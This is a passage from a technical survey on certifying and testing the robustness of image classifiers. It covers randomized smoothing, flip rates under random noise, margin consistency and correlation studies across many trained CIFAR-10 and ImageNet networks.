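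Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant near x. Suppose the rule assigns the same σ to every input within distance R_σ of x, and the classifier smoothed with that σ has a certified radius of R_c at x. Within the smaller of these two distances, the classifier uses the same σ and the certificate applies, so the label can't change.

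To establish R_σ, the method also smooths the rule that chooses σ. A network chooses σ from a short list, and the ordinary algorithm certifies the majority vote of its choices under noise. If the choice of σ has a certified radius of 0.9 and the label has one of 1.2, the final radius is the smaller of the two, 0.9. To train the network, the method certifies each training image with little computation at every σ on the list and uses the σ with the largest radius as the correct answer.

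The guarantee is as strong as that of ordinary smoothing and holds for each input separately. The two certifications' chances of failure add up, so each is allowed half of the permitted 0.1%. For 99,000 votes at σ = 0.5, halving the allowance lowers the label's radius by only about 0.001.

Sun and colleagues report that their method needs about 60% more computation at inference than ordinary smoothing. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.6% higher at radius 0.5 and 20.0% higher at 0.75 than with earlier methods that used input-dependent noise. Some of those earlier methods had to store regions around previous test inputs, so a certificate depended on the order of the inputs. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "dual randomized smoothing" for a different method, which splits an image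 into two smaller images and smooths each one.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because a certificate concerns the nearest change of label, which may not be the nearest adversarial example. An input can have a certified radius even if the classifier has mislabelled it or an attacker has already altered it. Their example is a classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 for every input. At σ = 0.5, it has a certified radius of 0.34 everywhere, whether or not the label is right.

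A certificate is more informative if the user knows how far an attacker can move an input. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the user receives an input with a certified radius of 0.6. If an attacker has altered it, the original lies within 0.5 and must have the same label. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard use of a certificate. An altered input with a changed label can also have a certificate, but its radius must be smaller than the distance the attacker moved it. A user who accepts only radii of at least 0.5 would therefore reject it, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. The user may still accept a wrong label, but only where the classifier would have mislabelled the original as well.

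In practice, an attacker need not respect the limit. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixels greatly while leaving the object easy to recognize, and an l2 certificate is unlikely to cover such a change. Cullen and colleagues also claim that an attacker can negate a certificate by using a different distance. This is too strong for l-infinity and the other standard distances, because their theorem converts a radius from one of these distances to another. But the converted radius can be very small, as the ImageNet example shows.

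Certificates may also help attackers by showing them where not to search. An attacker still can't change the label within a valid radius, but knowing the radius can make it easier to find an input outside it that gets a different label. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. That would help less against an attacker who has a copy of the base classifier and can count the votes directly.

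More broadly, they worry that people will hear "guarantee" and drop other precautions, which would make certification "security theater". They argue that partial protection could be worse than none, because a false sense of security could outweigh its benefit. That depends on how users behave, and they call for research on how the way certificates are presented affects what users expect. They also ask researchers to compare the resources that different kinds of certificate require, test them on data closer to real applications, and write code that others can audit. Differential privacy is a warning, since researchers found that rounding errors in computer arithmetic could break guarantees that were correct on paper.

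## What random-noise tests show about worst-case changes

The smoothing guarantee doesn't cover someone who queries the base classifier directly. That user can still measure the flip rate at an input, but a low rate doesn't establish that the nearest change of label is far away. The distance also depends on the shape of the decision boundary, which the flip rate alone doesn't determine.

### Noise near a flat boundary

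Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a robustness radius of 0.5, the boundary near it is flat, and a tester adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. The image has 3,072 coordinates, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is eleven times the radius. The label still almost never changes, because only movement at right angles to the boundary brings the image closer to it. The noise in that direction is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, so crossing the boundary requires a move of five standard deviations, which has probability Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million.

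Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turned this into a general relation. If the boundary is flat, an input moved in a random direction, forwards or backwards, has to travel about √d times the robustness radius before its label changes, where d is the number of coordinates. This is because a random unit vector has a component of only about 1/√d perpendicular to the boundary. For the CIFAR-10 image, the distance is about 55 × 0.5, or 28.

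Individual directions vary widely around that figure. Half of them need a distance of more than 41, and about 5% need less than 14.

The relation also covers changes that are partly random and partly chosen. If an attacker is limited to m randomly chosen directions but can pick the worst combination of them, the smallest successful change is about √(d/m) times the radius. When m is 1% of d, this factor is 10, so the attacker needs a change of about 5 instead of 28.

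Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on 1,000 images for each of several networks. When m was 1% of d, the smallest change they found averaged 1.10 times the predicted size for a small CIFAR-10 network and 1.04 times for a 19-layer ImageNet network.

For curved boundaries, the proof needs a limit on the curvature, which is measured by fitting balls against the boundary from either side and taking the radius of the smallest ball that fits snugly at any point. For a single random direction, two classes, 3,072 coordinates and 80% probability, the theorem requires that radius to be at least 17 million times the distance from the input to the boundary, which nobody can check for a real network. In two-dimensional slices through some networks' inputs, the boundaries looked flat enough for the theorem when m was a thousandth of d. The evidence for the relation is therefore stronger for partly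 chosen changes than for purely random ones, although it may well hold for boundaries that fail the theorem's condition.

### Predicting the distance from errors under noise

If the boundary is flat, a tester can calculate the robustness radius from the error rate under noise. Ford and colleagues checked how well this works for neural networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network mislabels 1% of noisy copies. A flat boundary would lie 2.33σ from the image. They compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient-based attack could find, searching up to a distance of 1.

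Most results for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to the prediction. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues conclude that nearby adversarial examples need no special explanation, since they appear at about the distance predicted from the error rate in noise.

The match is looser for single images. For one CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.04, the predicted distance to an error was 0.081, but the error found was at 0.159. The reported error rate of 0.21% would put the prediction at 0.114, so it is probably a misprint for 2.1%. For a photograph of a panda at σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The predicted distance to that label was 0.246, and an attack aimed at it succeeded at 0.189. An attack allowed any label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary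 with "indri" were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would have crossed it. A tester who looks only at the label that noise produces can therefore miss a much nearer wrong label.

For a boundary of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This bound applies to the noisy copies, not to the original image. Suppose a classifier returns A within distance 5.54 of an image and B everywhere else. At σ = 0.1, about half the noisy copies get the label B, so the flat-boundary formula gives a radius of about zero, when the true radius is 5.54. Without an assumption about the boundary's shape, a label flip proves only that the radius is no larger than the length of the noise that caused it.

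Noise tests can still expose defences that merely hide gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A flip rate uses no gradients, so a staircase function like the one Goodfellow built to make CLEVER overestimate robustness would not lower it.

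But a defence that fails this check can still be useful. Training on adversarial examples made one network for handwritten digits more robust to small, deliberately chosen changes but no more accurate under noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

File formats can also distort the test. One ImageNet network classified 57% of images correctly when the testers added severe Gaussian noise in memory, but 10% on publicly released JPEG files with the same kind of noise.

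### Classifiers that withstand noise and fail under small changes

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared random and adversarial changes to the same images. They split three image benchmarks into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a small convolutional network on each. They also tested two existing ImageNet networks with 1,000 classes.

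The experiment had three steps:

1. For each correctly classified image, compute the gradient of the loss and move the image in that direction. Try 256 distances up to 5 and record the smallest that changes the label.
2. For each image with a successful attack, draw 2,000 random changes from a ball whose radius is a multiple of the attack's length. In high dimensions, almost all of these draws have nearly the full length.
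3. Count the image as vulnerable to noise if any of the 2,000 draws changes its label.

The table gives the results on test images as percentages. The figures for the first three benchmarks are medians over several two-class problems. The noise columns include only images that were attacked successfully.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Attack succeeds | Any flip, noise 2 times as long | Any flip, 5 times | Any flip, 10 times |
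|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8 | 90.0 | 0.17 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.4 | 53.0 | 0.09 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
| German traffic signs | 98.5 | 77.0 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70.8 | 94.2 | not measured | not measured | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 66.5 | 97.1 | not measured | not measured | 1.4 |

The values in the last three columns would be far lower if they were flip rates. For one cat, the attack had length 1.94, and noise ten times as long changed the label in 83 of 2,000 draws, or 4.15%. For one aeroplane, the attack had length 0.39, and noise ten times as long changed the label in 4 of 2,000 draws, or 0.2%. Sutton (2024), in *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, summarises this as "Probabilistic stability does not prevent deterministic instability".

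Sutton and colleagues explain the results with a theorem about flat boundaries. If the boundary is at distance r and the noise comes from a ball of radius R, the flip rate is at most

½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

If the boundary is flat and d = 3,072, one draw of noise ten times as long as the radius has about a 1 in 10 million chance of flipping the label. With 2,000 draws per image, at most one image in 5,000 should show any flip. The CIFAR-10 networks showed flips on about 40% of images, so a flat boundary at the attack's distance can't explain the measurements.

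Applied to the flip rates, the flat-boundary formula puts the boundary about 0.61 from the cat image and 0.20 from the aeroplane image, well below the distances at which the attack succeeded. The attack may have been weak, since it follows a single gradient in a straight line and gives only an upper bound on the radius. Alternatively, the boundary may bend towards the image in many directions, so that noise reaches it more easily. A stronger attack would help to tell these explanations apart. The main observation holds either way, because even a weak attack found changes much shorter than the noise that usually failed to change the label.

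The theorem's exponential decline with d depends on a fixed noise length. If σ is fixed instead, the length grows in proportion to √d, and the flip rate at a flat boundary is Φ(−r/σ) for any d. Noise tests can therefore detect a flat boundary a few σ away, even when the input has many dimensions.

Sutton and colleagues also construct an exception in which noise of fixed length does reveal fragility. The two classes fill two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, with the decision boundary between them. When the dimension d is large, most points of a half-ball lie within a distance of order 1/√d of the flat face, and the noise moves a point towards the face by an amount of the same order. The flip rate therefore stays above a positive constant as d grows, but it falls towards zero if a gap of fixed width separates the classes.

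From these results, they argue that defences based on random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. This is a fair objection to searching with fixed-length noise for the base classifier's nearest label change. It doesn't apply to the smoothing certificate, which concerns the majority vote and doesn't require finding that change.

They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and concluded that this lowers accuracy without making attacks much harder. With uniform noise of up to 0.5 in each coordinate, median test accuracy over nine pairs of classes fell from 95.8% to 88.8%, while the share of images that could be successfully attacked rose from 90.0% to 98.0%. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moderately increased the distance to the nearest error.

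The studies used different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement. Sutton and colleagues count any successful attack up to length 5, but the average successful attack on the original networks was between 0.35 and 1.47, depending on the pair of classes. A network could double its robustness radius for most images without changing that count. In their results, the average attack length grew for five of the nine pairs and shrank for four.

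### What zero flips establish

If a tester draws n noisy copies of an image and none changes the label, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is about 3/n, by the same calculation used for unanimous votes in smoothing. The bound is 0.15% for 2,000 draws and 0.03% for 10,000.

If the boundary is flat, this also bounds the radius. At σ = 0.1, a flip rate of at most 0.03% means the boundary is at least 3.43σ, or 0.34, away. To establish a radius of 0.5 with the same noise, the tester would need about 10 million draws without a flip. Increasing σ to 0.25 raises the flip rate for a boundary at that distance to 2.3%, which a few thousand draws can measure well. But with larger noise, the draws reach more distant parts of the boundary, where the assumption of flatness may be less accurate.

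If no noise sample flips the label, that gives no lower bound on the base classifier's robustness radius without an assumption about the shape of its decision regions. Suppose a classifier labels every input A except those in a ball of radius 0.05, which it labels B. If the ball's nearest point is 0.05 from the image, the robustness radius at the image is 0.05.

To land in this ball, the noise must have a length between 0.05 and 0.15 and point roughly toward the ball's center. At σ = 0.1, about 7% of noisy copies land in the ball in two dimensions, and about 1 in 7 million do in ten dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise almost always has a length near 5.5, and the probability of hitting the ball is less than 1 in 10^5,600, so no feasible number of random draws would hit it.

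The smoothed classifier is nevertheless very robust here. With 100,000 unanimous votes and the usual 0.1% chance of error, its certified radius is 0.38 at σ = 0.1 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5. As with the small disc in the linear example, both certificates are correct for the smoothed classifier but not for the base classifier, whose radius is only 0.05. A product that displays the smoothed certificate but takes its labels from the base classifier would overstate the radius by a factor of about 8 at σ = 0.1 and about 38 at σ = 0.5.

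Experiments are needed to find out how common such pockets are in trained networks. In two of the image slices that Ford and colleagues drew, an error found by noise and an error found by an attack lay in the same connected region, whose edge looked nearly flat. This suggests that isolated pockets aren't the usual cause of adversarial examples, but slices can't rule them out. Someone could also create a pocket deliberately. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) describes earlier research on backdoors, which are hidden violations of robustness that a dishonest training service can plant in a classifier. In the most general case, no efficient test can distinguish a robust model from one with a backdoor.

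### Estimating very small flip rates

Plain sampling is also inefficient when the flip rate is small but still important. To estimate a rate of 3 in 10 million to within about 10%, a tester needs more than 300 million draws. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) reduce the number of draws by splitting the rare event into a series of more common ones.

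Their method uses the scores as well as the labels. For each noisy copy, it calculates s, the highest rival score minus the score of the original label. The label changes when s reaches zero. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw N noisy copies and calculate s for each.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of the copies exceed, such as the top 10%.
3. Discard the other copies, and duplicate the remaining ones until there are N again.
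4. Move each copy through a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level. The acceptance rule keeps the copies distributed like the original noise, restricted to the region above the level.
5. Set a higher level in the same way, and repeat until the level reaches zero.
6. Multiply the shares together to get the flip rate.

A flip rate of 2.9 in 10 million, for instance, is the product of six shares of 10% and a final share of 29%. With 1,000 copies and 100 random steps at each level, this would take about 600,000 queries. The procedure also produces examples of noise that changes the label, which prove that such noise exists.

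If no change of label is possible, the level approaches its maximum without reaching zero, so Webb and colleagues choose a minimum probability in advance. The running estimate can only fall, so the procedure stops and reports zero once the estimate drops below that minimum. A reported zero means that the final estimate would have been smaller than the chosen minimum. The true flip rate may still be above zero, because the copies may have missed a region where the label changes.

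Even a perfect estimate for the pocket in 3,072 dimensions would fall below any practical minimum, and reporting zero would be a reasonable description of random noise. The random steps might still find the pocket if the scores declined gradually towards it, but not if they began to decline only at its edge.

Webb and colleagues argue that the flip rate can be enough without the radius, because many applications have an acceptable level of risk and only need failures to be rare. This argument is persuasive for sensor noise and other accidental changes, where the probability of failure roughly matches how often failures occur. That probability is much less relevant when an attacker can search for failures.

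### Robustness curves under Gaussian noise

A test at one noise level may not show how quickly a classifier gets worse as noise increases. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, raise the noise level σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and plot an upper limit on the model's error at each level. They scale the noise in each numerical feature by its standard deviation so that features in different units get comparable noise.

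For classifiers, the error is a form of the Brier score. It is half the sum of the squared differences between the predicted class probabilities and the correct values (1 for the true class and 0 for the others). The score ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely confident wrong one. The method adds noise to the test set many times and finds the value that the average score stays below in 95% of the trials.

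The resulting curve shows how this limit grows with σ. Levene and Harris fit a Gompertz function to it, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. The fit gives a growth rate for comparing data sets and identifies the range of noise over which the error grows only slowly. They tested classification on medical records of heart disease and breast cancer and on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The tests need only the model's outputs.

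These curves differ from flip rates because the Brier score can rise when the model becomes less confident, even if no label changes. Averaging also hides rare failures. If one of the 1,000 digit images went from a perfect prediction to a completely wrong one, the average would rise by only 0.001, compared with a score of 0.0137 without noise. The 95% limit applies to the average over the test set under random noise, so it doesn't limit the error on any particular image or under a chosen change.

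### Using the flip rate to repair a classifier

Flip rates lead to a worst-case guarantee if the tester is allowed to change the classifier. Lange and Vasilyan study the *boundary volume*, which is the probability that a random input has a differently labelled point within distance r. They want it to be small for classifiers that approximate a halfspace, which is a two-class classifier with a flat boundary.

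The fastest known method for learning such a classifier from data with some wrong labels fits a polynomial and uses its sign as the label. The result can be accurate but fragile. The sign of a product of many coordinates is one example of a fragile polynomial classifier. With 100 Gaussian coordinates, about 55% of inputs have at least one coordinate within 0.01 of zero, and a tiny change to that coordinate can reverse the label. For a single flat boundary through the origin, only 0.8% of inputs are within 0.01 of the boundary.

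Their repair step estimates the flip rate at the input and reverses the label if the rate exceeds a threshold. With two classes and a threshold of one half, this is the majority vote used in smoothing. They add a guarantee about the share of inputs near a change of label, based on the flip rate averaged over inputs.

This argument ignores sampling error. Moving an input by σ/4 changes each label's share of the votes by at most 10 percentage points. If the majority changes within that distance, the vote at the original input must be between 40% and 60%, so the base classifier's flip rate there is at least 40%. If the flip rate averages 2% over all inputs, at most 5% of inputs can have a rate that high, because 5% × 40% is already 2%. The repaired classifier therefore has a robustness radius of at least σ/4 on at least 95% of inputs.

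The repair also changes some labels, which could reduce accuracy. Lange and Vasilyan limit this using the *isolation probability*, the share of inputs whose flip rate exceeds a high threshold. Their full algorithm fits a polynomial while keeping the average flip rate and the isolation probability low, converts the polynomial into a classifier, and then applies the repair. All queries to the repaired classifier use the same random draws, so a given input always gets the same label.

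The final error rate exceeds the best halfspace's by at most a constant multiple of ε, and the boundary volume is at most a constant multiple of r + ε. Both bounds require inputs from a suitably well-behaved distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. The required number of examples is d raised to a power of about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1 that power is on the order of 100, so the theorem shows what efficient learning can achieve in principle but does not provide a practical method for images.

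The repair step removes the pocket from the earlier example. The flip rate at the original image doesn't reveal the pocket, but the flip rate at the pocket's centre is almost 100%, so the repair changes the label there from B to A. The repair can't restore the original label when an attacker pushes an input well past a flat boundary. At σ = 0.1, an input 0.3 beyond the boundary keeps its new label in about 99.9% of noisy copies, so the repaired classifier returns that label too.

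## Correlation studies: do margins and sensitivity predict measured robustness?

Computing a logit margin takes one query, whereas searching for the smallest input change that flips the label takes many. If the margin rose and fell with the size of that change, a user could measure the margin and skip most of the searching. Lipschitz bounds and noise tests don't show whether it does, because a bound can greatly underestimate a network's robustness and the flip rate under noise can greatly overestimate it. Researchers have therefore measured margins, slopes and robustness radii on trained networks and calculated how well they correlate.

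### Ranking inputs and ranking networks

A measure can correctly rank a network's inputs by robustness and still rank networks wrongly. Suppose three images have robustness radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 under network A, with logit margins of 1, 2 and 3. Under network B, their radii are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and their margins are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Within each network, the images have the same order by margin as by radius. But B's radii are twice as large as A's and its margins are half as large, so comparing average margins would wrongly identify A as the more robust network.

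Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measures how well two rankings agree. To compare margins with radii, it takes every pair of images and checks whether the one with the larger margin also has the larger radius:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Four images form six pairs. If two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs agree. Multiplying all logits by 10 leaves τ unchanged because only the order matters. But τ counts every reversed pair equally, whether the two radii are 0.030 and 0.031 or 0.01 and 0.1.

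The radii come from searches, so they are upper bounds. If a search overshoots by about the same proportion on every image, the ranking is still right. If it overshoots by a larger proportion on some images, they will appear more robust than they are, and τ may be too high or too low.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the logit margin m and the robustness radius r put all inputs in the same order:

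r(x₁) ≤ r(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂), for every pair of inputs.

They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for detecting fragile inputs with a margin threshold. An input is vulnerable if its radius is at most ε. If a network is margin-consistent, then for any finite sample and any ε, there is a threshold λ such that the vulnerable inputs are exactly those with a margin of at most λ. One such λ is the margin of the vulnerable input with the largest radius. The other vulnerable inputs have radii no larger than that one, so their margins are at most λ. Inputs that aren't vulnerable have larger radii, so their margins are above λ.

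The converse also holds, because a single pair of inputs that margin and radius rank in opposite orders makes perfect detection impossible for some ε. Suppose one input has radius 0.3 and margin 1, and another has radius 0.1 and margin 2. At ε = 0.1 only the second is vulnerable, but any margin threshold high enough to flag it also flags the first.

The theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. To find it, somebody has to search for the radii of at least some images.

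To test how close real networks come to this ideal, Ngnawé and colleagues took 19 CIFAR-10 networks and 13 CIFAR-100 networks, all trained to resist l-infinity changes and most of them from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. Ordinary networks would be of little use here, because almost every image is vulnerable under them. For each network, they estimated the robustness radius of all 10,000 test images by searching for the smallest change to each image that changes its predicted label. To check the estimates, they calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated radius above 8/255, then compared it with the network's accuracy under a separate set of attacks limited to 8/255. The two figures differed on average by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100, which supports the estimates for radii near 8/255.

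On CIFAR-10, τ was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the 19 networks. The other two had values of 0.28 and 0.43. On CIFAR-100, τ ranged from 0.74 to 0.85. The table lists eight of the networks by their labels in the study, and all columns after τ are percentages. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen image that isn't vulnerable, so guessing gives 50%. The false-alarm column is the share of non-vulnerable images that a margin threshold flags when set high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

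| Network | Test set | τ | AUROC | False alarms | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67.5 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 41.4 |
| XU80 | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 93.7 | 63.9 |
| MR0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 93.0 | 29.8 | 79.7 | 39.1 |
| CU80 | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 96.9 | 17.9 | 92.2 | 67.7 |
| AD10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 97.9 | 13.3 | 80.2 | 51.1 |
| HE1 | CIFAR-100 | 0.74 | 94.4 | 30.4 | 59.2 | 28.4 |
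| RI1 | CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 96.6 | 18.1 | 53.8 | 19.0 |
| RA11 | CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 98.0 | 12.4 | 61.5 | 28.9 |

Suppose the threshold has a false-alarm rate of 20% on some network, and 500 of 1,000 images are vulnerable. The threshold catches 475 of the vulnerable images, misses 25, and wrongly flags 100 of the others. That is accurate enough for choosing which images to search thoroughly, but it is a poor substitute for a certificate because the user doesn't know which 25 it missed.

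Across the whole set of networks, the strength of the correlation (τ) did not depend on accuracy under attack, so a high τ doesn't mean that a network is robust. For example, RI1 has a τ of 0.83 but gets only 19% of images right under attack, while XU80 has a τ of 0.43 and gets 64% right.

The thresholds also vary widely between networks. To catch 95% of vulnerable images, the threshold had to be 11.04 for one CIFAR-10 network and 1.69 for another, although their τ values were almost the same (0.75 and 0.78). An image with a logit margin of 5 would be flagged as vulnerable on the first network but not on the second. A user therefore can't reuse one network's threshold on another, or rank the two networks by their margins.

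Ngnawé and colleagues report that the results extend to ImageNet and to CIFAR-10 networks trained for l2 robustness. They also use the margin to estimate accuracy under attack with little computation. They search for the radii of 500 random images, find the margin threshold that best reproduces the accuracy under attack on those images, and then count the images in the full test set that are classified correctly with a margin above that threshold. The estimates were accurate for the strongly margin-consistent networks but not for the two exceptions.

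### Why a slope limit does not fix the order

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can still fail to be margin-consistent. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, then m(x) is at most L·r(x), so an input near the boundary cannot have a large margin, but an input far from the boundary can have a small one. With L = 1, for example, an input with radius 1 may have a margin of 0.9 while an input with radius 2 has a margin of 0.1.

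For margins to rank inputs in the same order as their radii, the margin would also need a lower limit, say m(x) ≥ c·r(x), which a Lipschitz constraint does not provide. Then if r(x₂) is more than L/c times r(x₁), the margins must be in the same order, since m(x₂) ≥ c·r(x₂) > L·r(x₁) ≥ m(x₁). With L = 1 and c = 0.5, the margin would correctly order any two inputs whose radii differ by more than a factor of two.

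Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that robustly trained networks come close to having both limits. They hypothesize that the layers before the last one stretch distances by roughly the same factor everywhere, at least in the direction of the boundary. The distance to the boundary measured in the features, the numbers that enter the last layer, would then be proportional to the distance measured in the input. In support, they found that an image's radius correlates with the distance between its features and those of its nearest label-changing copy, and that this feature distance correlates with the logit margin.

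In the linear case, the radius is the margin divided by the sensitivity. If the sensitivity is about the same at every image, the margin alone can rank images correctly by radius. The hypothesis is in effect that robust training makes the sensitivity this uniform.

### The two exceptions

The correlations for DI0 and XU80 may be low because their last layers violate the assumption that all pairs of class weight vectors are equally far apart. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this on most of the networks by replacing the logit margin with the exact distance to the nearest decision boundary in feature space. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.32 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.45 for XU80, so most of the disagreement must come from earlier layers.

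Both networks were trained with methods designed to increase the robustness radius directly. This may not be a coincidence, because moving the boundary away from particular images could change how the radius relates to the margin. But two networks are too few to tell.

The features still contained information about the radius. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small five-layer network to predict the radius from them. They used 5,000 training images whose radii they had estimated by searching, and held back 1,000 of these for validation. The network's output, which they call a pseudo-margin, raised τ to 0.57 for DI0 and 0.62 for XU80. The false-alarm rate fell from 82.6% to 51.1% for DI0 and from 83.4% to 33.0% for XU80. A user who sees only the scores can't apply this method, because it needs the features.

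Margins could also fail in a different way, by no longer ranking images within a class, if training continues long after a network has fitted all its training data. The features of each class then tend to collapse onto a single point. If they collapsed completely, all images of a class would have the same margin. Ngnawé and colleagues note that real networks don't collapse completely, and that the remaining differences may hold the information about the robustness radius.

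Consistency was measured only on ordinary test images. The label-changing copies found by the searches had very small margins. For MR0, 99% had margins of at most 0.04, far below the detection threshold of 8.35, so a margin test would flag them. But the searches stopped at the boundary, and an attacker who knows about the test would push the image further until its margin exceeded the threshold.

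If the network were margin-consistent on altered images too, an attacker limited to changes of size ε could not change the label and keep the margin above λ. An altered image with a margin above λ would have a radius above ε, so the network would give the original, which lies within ε of it, the same label. The attacker therefore has to find altered images that break the consistency. Nobody can infer how hard that is from a correlation on unaltered test images, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave the question to future research.

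### Gradient length and errors on new data

Much of the research that compares whole networks tries to predict the generalization gap rather than robustness. The gap is the accuracy on training data minus the accuracy on new data from the same source. A network with a small gap can still be easy to attack, so a measure that predicts the gap does not necessarily predict the robustness radius.

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, related the gap to a form of sensitivity. For each test image, they take the slope of every class probability with respect to every input coordinate. For ten classes and a colour image of 24 by 24 pixels, that is 17,280 slopes. The square root of the sum of their squares is the Jacobian norm, written ‖J‖, and the network's score is its average over the test images. If an image receives very small Gaussian noise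 of standard deviation σ, then

E[ squared l2 change in the probabilities ] ≈ σ²‖J‖².

The norm therefore measures the effect of typical small noise. For ten classes, it is at most 3 times the steepest slope in any direction, because the ten probabilities add up to 1.

They trained 335,671 fully connected networks with widths from 1 to 65,536 units, depths from 2 to 65 layers, and various optimizers and activation functions. To separate generalization from the ability to fit the data, they kept only the 2,160 CIFAR-10 networks with 100% training accuracy and the 2,097 CIFAR-100 networks with at least 99.9%. Networks with larger Jacobian norms had larger generalization gaps. The same pattern appeared in a smaller experiment on four image benchmarks. They present the relationship as scatter plots, without a correlation coefficient.

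They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single respect. Training on true labels instead of random ones, adding shifted and mirrored images, using ReLU units instead of units that saturate, and updating the weights on small batches each reduced both the gap and the Jacobian norm. These pairs are better evidence than the scatter plots because a difference in network size can't explain the results. But they don't show that lower sensitivity caused the smaller gap, since each change could have affected both.

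The correlation has a partly mechanical explanation. Novak and colleagues found that the slopes of the logits predicted test performance less well than the slopes of the probabilities, and they derived a formula that helps explain why. If p is the probability of the correct class, and the logits are about equally steep everywhere, then the slope of p is roughly proportional to

p(1 − p).

This is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. The Jacobian norm therefore depends on both the network's confidence and the steepness of its scores. Most images with the highest norms were misclassified. But some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones, as expected from the formula when a network is confident and wrong.

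Two models can have different gradients but the same robustness radius. The linear classifier with logit margin 2 and gradient length 4 has a radius of 0.5. Its top probability is 0.88, and the slope of that probability is 0.88 × 0.12 × 4, or about 0.42. Doubling the weights leaves the radius at 0.5 but doubles the gradient length of the logit margin to 8. The top probability rises to 0.98, and its slope falls by two thirds, to about 0.14.

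In another experiment, they measured the Jacobian norm along ellipses in input space. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the norm dropped sharply near training images and was nearly constant along ellipses through random points. Sensitivity averaged over random inputs, such as noise stability for Gaussian vectors, may therefore be a poor predictor of a network's behaviour near real images.

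### More than 1,300 networks under attack

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, studied the equivalent gap for attacked images. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, covering every usable combination of eight settings: three architectures, four training methods, the number of attack steps used in training, the optimizer, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. They attacked training and test images with a ten-step gradient attack limited to 8/255. The robust generalization gap is

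share of test images that the attack makes wrong − share of training images that it makes wrong.

A network that withstands the attack on all training images and 60% of test images has a gap of 40 points. One that withstands it on 35% of training images and 33% of test images has a gap of only 2 points, but is much less robust on test images. So a measure that correlates with this gap may not correlate with robustness.

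Each measure is an average over the training images, either unaltered or attacked. The table gives τ between some of the measures and the gap. For the last column, Kim and colleagues grouped networks by their loss on attacked training images, in steps of 0.1, and compared only networks in the same group.

| Measure | τ over all networks | τ among networks with similar loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin, unaltered images | 0.24 | −0.02 |
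| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Loss, attacked images | −0.78 | −0.12 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Input gradient length, unaltered images | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Input gradient length, attacked images | −0.34 | −0.12 |

Surprisingly, the strongest correlation was a positive one between a network's margins on attacked training images and its robust generalization gap. Kim and colleagues conclude that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalization.

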